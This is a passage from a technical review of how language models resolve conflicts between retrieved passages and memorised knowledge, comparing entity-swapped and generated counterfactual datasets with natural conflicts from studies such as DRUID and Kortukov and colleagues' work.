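Krestnikov warns that only the consistent column can be interpreted, so the difference between the columns is not evidence that the models preferred truth only when the falsehoods were random. Suppose half of the training sentences about the Seine place it in Paris, and the other half spread it evenly over 1,000 other cities. A model that copies these frequencies gives Paris a probability of 50% and each other city 0.05%. Paris is then 1,000 times as likely as any other city, although the model assigns the same total probability to true and false sentences.

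The altered paragraphs contained a median of eight replaced names, so random substitution could produce a very large number of false versions. A model that only copied frequencies would score close to 100% on those pairs, so 70% is not evidence of a preference for truth. With consistent substitution there is one false version, and the same model would score 50%. The observed scores of 46% to 49% show no preference for the true text. They don't show a preference for falsehood either, because Krestnikov could not properly control for length in these paragraphs.

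In mathematical problems he could list all the possible errors and add up their probabilities:

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_j P(\text{false}_j)}$$

When he increased the number of false rules from one to two, pair accuracy rose from 47.0% to 79.1%, while this share stayed at about 48%. The largest of the four models slightly preferred correct solutions to random errors, with a share of 59.0% compared with a pair accuracy of 87.4%. Against a consistent false rule, its share was 48.8%. Frequency mattered more when the false rule was consistent. When 80% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

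In this study, "consistent" means that each swap is applied across the whole corpus. If every "Jane Austen" became "Charles Dickens", paragraphs about *Emma* would change too, but a paragraph could still refer to Dickens as "her". A collection of coherent counterfactual passages can also be inconsistent as a corpus, with Dickens writing *Pride and Prejudice* in one passage and Austen writing it in another. The models were given no passage to draw on, so the results show what they learned to predict in text, not how much they rely on context.

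If a training set always replaced Austen with Dickens, a model could memorise the new answer and give it without reading the passage, which would look like context reliance on a test with the same replacement. Li, Rawat and colleagues checked for this by asking their trained models the training questions without a passage. Answers matching the false ones rose only from 0.6% to 0.7% in the largest PaLM model, and from 6.1% to 7.2% in the 3-billion-parameter T5, the largest rise among the five models. The training data also included questions without a passage, for which the correct response was the model's earlier answer. This probably helped preserve the model's stored knowledge.

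## How constructed conflicts compare with real documents

Researchers build conflict passages to learn how models would handle documents a search engine might return. Even unedited documents can contradict a model's memory, because the model has stored something wrong or outdated. A few studies have used these natural conflicts to check the results from constructed ones.

### Correcting a wrong memory with a true passage

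Kortukov and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by pairing questions that a model answered wrongly from memory with unaltered passages containing the right answer. For example, a model that answers that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873 is given a passage containing the correct answer, cholera. They discarded questions the model had answered correctly without a passage, and used an entailment model to discard answers that the passage supports, such as ones that are only too broad. For Llama2-7B, this left 6,916 of 12,836 Natural Questions items. They built similar sets from five other datasets.

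The models rarely kept their wrong answers. Llama2-7B did so in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B in 0.1% to 6.2%. Kortukov and colleagues contrast these rates with the much higher ones Longpre and colleagues found with entity-swapped passages. They agree with Xie and colleagues that the quality of the passage matters.

Wrong memories are probably weaker and easier to override, though, so the quality of the text may not be the reason. On Natural Questions, Llama2-7B kept its answer in 1.4% of cases and gave the passage's answer in 79.6%, a memorization ratio of 1.7%. With swapped passages, Longpre and colleagues' T5 model had a ratio of 1.5% on questions whose answers it had never seen in training. The two models differ in many ways, but the similar ratios suggest that swapped text can produce ratios as low as real text does when a model has little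 memory of the answer. The prompt used with the real passages also included an instruction to extract the answer "directly from the context".

With real passages, Llama2-7B also gave neither its remembered answer nor the correct one in 9.3% of cases on SQuAD and 36.3% on SearchQA, so editing can't be the only cause of such answers. However, the model had already got these questions wrong once, and they may be harder than the ones researchers use for swaps.

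### When the passage mentions the memorised answer

When a model did keep its wrong answer, that answer was often in the passage. In one example, the question is who was the main performer at "this year's" Super Bowl halftime show. The model's remembered answer is Beyoncé, who appears in the passage as a guest of the headliner, Coldplay. Across the six datasets, the remembered answer appeared in 5% to 28% of all the passages given to Llama2-7B, but in 32% to 88% of the passages where the model kept that answer. Its presence raised the chance of keeping the wrong answer by 4 to 11 percentage points, an effect that Kortukov and colleagues call parametric bias.

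They tested the explanation by changing the passages. Blanking out the start of the remembered answer cut how often Llama2-7B kept that answer on Natural Questions from 1.4% to 0.7%. Correct answers didn't increase, so the model mostly moved to other wrong answers. The researchers then added the remembered answer after the original passages, labelled "Unrelated text". The model kept its answer in 12.5% of cases, and its correct answers fell from 79.6% to 70.1%. A model might also copy a conspicuous name that it had never associated with the question, so adding some other name in the same place would show how much of this effect depends on memory.

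The finding matters for both kinds of constructed passage. An exact swap removes the full original name but may leave a short form such as "Austen", which could have the same effect as Beyoncé's name. A generated passage usually doesn't mention the original answer, while real documents often do because they discuss several people or places of the same type. A model's high reliance on a generated passage may therefore overstate how well it would read a real document that names both candidates.

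### Evidence from the web in DRUID

Hagström and colleagues compared constructed evidence with real web text using their dataset DRUID. They collected 1,329 claims, mostly from fact-checking sites, and up to five pieces of evidence for each. Where available, one piece was the fact-checker's own summary. For the others, they searched Google and Bing for the claim and used a ranking model to pick the most relevant paragraphs from the pages returned. Two crowdworkers judged each of the 5,490 pieces. In the final labels, 1,760 refute their claim, 909 support it, 2,730 are insufficient to settle it and 91 are irrelevant.

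The comparison used two constructed datasets. CounterFact fills templates with altered facts from Wikidata. A typical claim is "Geoffrey Hinton is employed by BBC". The supporting evidence repeats that sentence, and the refuting evidence has Google in place of the BBC. For ConflictQA, the claims are answers that Llama2-7B gave from memory, and the evidence is a mixture of generated passages and Wikipedia text. These are some of the average properties of the evidence:

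| Property | CounterFact | ConflictQA | DRUID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 45 | 570 | 745 |
| Perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | 172.9 | 7.6 | 16.1 |
| Perplexity for Pythia 6.9B | 113.4 | 9.3 | 18.1 |
| Words of the claim that recur in the evidence | 93% | 76% | 66% |
| Names in the claim that recur in the evidence | 75% | 69% | 56% |
| Evidence that refers to an outside source | 0% | 27% | 41% |

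The template sentences are much harder for models to predict than web text, partly because half of them are false and partly because they are short and give little context for predicting each word. The generated passages in ConflictQA are easier to predict than web text. Hagström and colleagues conclude that both methods "inevitably induce properties" that interfere with studies of how models use context.

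### Scoring how far evidence moves a model

To measure context use, Hagström and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B to judge each claim as "True", "False" or "None", with and without the evidence. For each answer $t$, they compared its probability given the claim $C$ alone with its probability given the evidence $E$ as well, and scaled the change by the largest change possible:

$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{1 - P(t \mid C)} & \text{if } P(t \mid C,E) \ge P(t \mid C) \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{P(t \mid C)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

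The accumulated context usage, or ACU, averages these changes over the three answers:

$$\mathrm{ACU} = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{t} D(t)\, \Delta P(t)$$

$D(t)$ is 1 if the evidence should make answer $t$ more likely and −1 if it should make it less likely. For refuting evidence, it is 1 for "False" and −1 for "True" and "None". In one example, Llama read a claim that the Danish Outdoor Council has its headquarters in Perth, then evidence that they are in Copenhagen. Its probability for "False" rose from 0.69 to 0.84, which is 0.48 of the possible increase. "True" fell from 0.14 to 0.01 and "None" from 0.17 to 0.15, which are 0.93 and 0.12 of the possible decreases. The score is the average of the three fractions, (0.48 + 0.93 + 0.12)/3, or 0.51. A negative score means the probabilities moved away from the evidence overall, which the researchers call context-repulsion.

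The next table gives the average scores, along with the share of evidence that contradicted the verdict Llama gave without it. (The paper prints sums over the three answers, divided by three in this table to match the formula.)

| Evidence | Llama score | Pythia score | Contradicts Llama's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, supporting | 0.37 | 0.06 | 97% |
| CounterFact, refuting | 0.13 | −0.10 | 3% |
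| ConflictQA, supporting | 0.55 | 0.58 | 29% |
| ConflictQA, refuting | −0.07 | −0.22 | 71% |
| DRUID, supporting | 0.13 | 0.25 | 58% |
| DRUID, refuting | 0.43 | 0.01 | 7% |

Hagström and colleagues conclude that constructed datasets exaggerate both context-repulsion and the use of supporting evidence. Three of the four scores for refuting evidence in the constructed datasets were negative, while neither DRUID score was. Llama also used supporting evidence less in DRUID than in either constructed dataset, though Pythia used it least in CounterFact.

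The last column complicates this reading because Llama called 92% of the refuted DRUID claims false before it saw any evidence. Its high score there mostly shows that it became more confident in its initial verdict. In the rows where most of the evidence conflicted with Llama's verdict, the scores are 0.37 for template sentences, 0.13 for real evidence and −0.07 for ConflictQA. The score for real evidence falls between those for the two constructed datasets, and neither predicts it well.

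The number of refuted ConflictQA claims that Llama called true fell from 5,709 to 2,826 out of 8,023, but most of the change went to "None". The score counts "None" as a move away from refuting evidence, so Llama's negative score doesn't mean that it rejected the passages. "None" can be a sensible verdict. For example, the passage meant to refute the claim that George Rankin is a lawyer describes a soldier and politician of that name, but doesn't say that he never practised law. Pythia's result has a different explanation, because it called at least 97% of the ConflictQA claims true whether the evidence supported or refuted them.

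Whether constructed data inflate context use overall also depends on the prompt, at least for Llama. With the prompt that the researchers had tuned on 390 DRUID samples, Llama's average score over all kinds of evidence was 0.28 on DRUID, 0.25 on CounterFact and 0.24 on ConflictQA. With a plain prompt that had no worked examples, it scored 0.11 on DRUID and 0.19 on each of the others.

On DRUID, individual properties of the text, such as length or perplexity, correlated at most weakly with context use. But both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking page. Such pages address the claim directly and give several arguments in assertive language, and Hagström and colleagues suspect that the models respond to the combination of these properties. If so, matching a constructed passage to real text on length or perplexity alone won't make models treat it like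 real text.

The study uses template sentences, which are closer to the one-line conflicts of Fouilhé and colleagues. It can't show whether swapped encyclopedia passages or coherent rewritings of real documents come closer to web text, because it tests neither.

### Existing texts that disagree with each other

A dataset that contains both unaltered and altered texts could allow a more direct comparison. Of the 5,781 conflicts that Yang and colleagues collected, 4,047 keep their original text. GPT-5 added conflicting evidence or dates to the other 1,734. But the researchers report results by type of conflict, not separately for unaltered and altered texts, and the types involve different tasks. For example, GPT-5 answered 61.5% of the misinformation questions correctly, but for conflicts of perspective the models wrote summaries, which the researchers scored on how evenly they used the sources.

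Yang and colleagues call an item "preserved" if they left its text as they found it, but that text wasn't always natural. All 1,000 conflicts about ambiguous names come from AmbigDocs, a dataset they list as synthetic, so at most about 3,000 of the preserved items can be natural conflicts.

Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish conflicting sets of texts from consistent ones did well on Perspectrum, where short statements openly affirm or deny a claim. They stayed near chance on news articles from AllSides, where outlets differ in what they emphasise or omit. A probe that detects blunt contradictions between passages may therefore miss much of the disagreement between real documents.

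Single-passage tests also leave out the effect of text order, which is present in real retrieval. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised texts about different people with the same name, Yang and colleagues attributed 69.0% of the response to the first text. After they shuffled the texts, whichever came first still accounted for 59.0%, so most of the first text's advantage came from its position.

### Equal plausibility without any memory

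Real documents differ in both source and plausibility. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) removed the difference in plausibility to study whether models prefer some sources to others. It took 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities and changed one attribute at a time, such as a birth date or a profession, to an equally plausible value, which gave 7,440 conflicting pairs. Each pair appears as two tables, so that writing style has no influence, and in both orders, to balance any preference for position.

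They asked 13 models to choose between the two values, first without sources and then with an invented source for each table. If $A$ is one of the values, $C$ the prompt without sources and $C'$ the prompt with them, the source preference is

$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C)$$

A positive value means that the model prefers the source given for $A$ to the competing source. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to both private individuals and social media users. Repeating the claim from the less trusted source could reverse the preference.

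Because the entities are fictional, the models have no stored answers for the pairs to contradict, so the design can't show how a model weighs a passage against what it knows. It also can't compare swapped with rewritten text, since the tables contain no prose to make coherent. The researchers left out changes of gender and spouse because these interact with other attributes, so they avoided the changes most likely to leave contradictory facts behind.

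The design can show that a source label influences answers when nothing else favours either side. This suggests another difference between swapped and generated passages, since the official website cited in the generated passage about Néma, for example, may influence a model's answer regardless of the passage's coherence. The evidence from real text is weaker. In DRUID, a reference to an outside source made little difference to context use, but that measure counted any reference, from a study to a news channel, and didn't separate trusted sources from others.

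### Why natural conflicts are an imperfect standard

In a constructed conflict, researchers know which answer they changed. With real text, they have to establish what each document says and whether it is true. The DRUID annotators agreed fairly well overall (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but alpha was only 0.50 on claims from the Northern Irish site FactCheckNI. The passages in Kortukov and colleagues' study come with reference answers, but some of those answers depend on the date. For example, Beyoncé is the wrong answer for the 2016 halftime show but the right one for 2013, as the passage mentions. A model that gives her name may have remembered a true fact and misjudged which year the question meant.

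About half of the DRUID evidence appeared after the claim it addresses, and 41% came from fact-checking pages, which may contain a verdict on the claim. A model that follows such a page may be responding to the verdict, the source or the arguments.

Natural conflicts also usually lack a matched pair, meaning a second document that differs from the first only in its answer. A difference between real and constructed evidence can therefore come from the topic, length or difficulty of the question. Real documents can supply the unedited conflicts that the four-cell control needs, but not with everything else held constant.

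Researchers could reduce this problem by building the constructed passages from natural conflicts. The passage about Tesla's cholera already conflicts with the answer of the model that memorized malaria. A program could replace "cholera" with "typhoid", and a language model could rewrite the passage coherently around typhoid. Another rewrite could keep cholera and change only the wording. The original and these three versions would all contradict the same memorized answer. The construction that produced answers closest to those for the original would be the better predictor of how the model treats real documents.

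Such a test would mostly cover weak memories, because a true document can't contradict a memory that is still correct. The main exception is recently changed facts, such as the reigning football world champions, because a model may have a very strong memory of the old answer.
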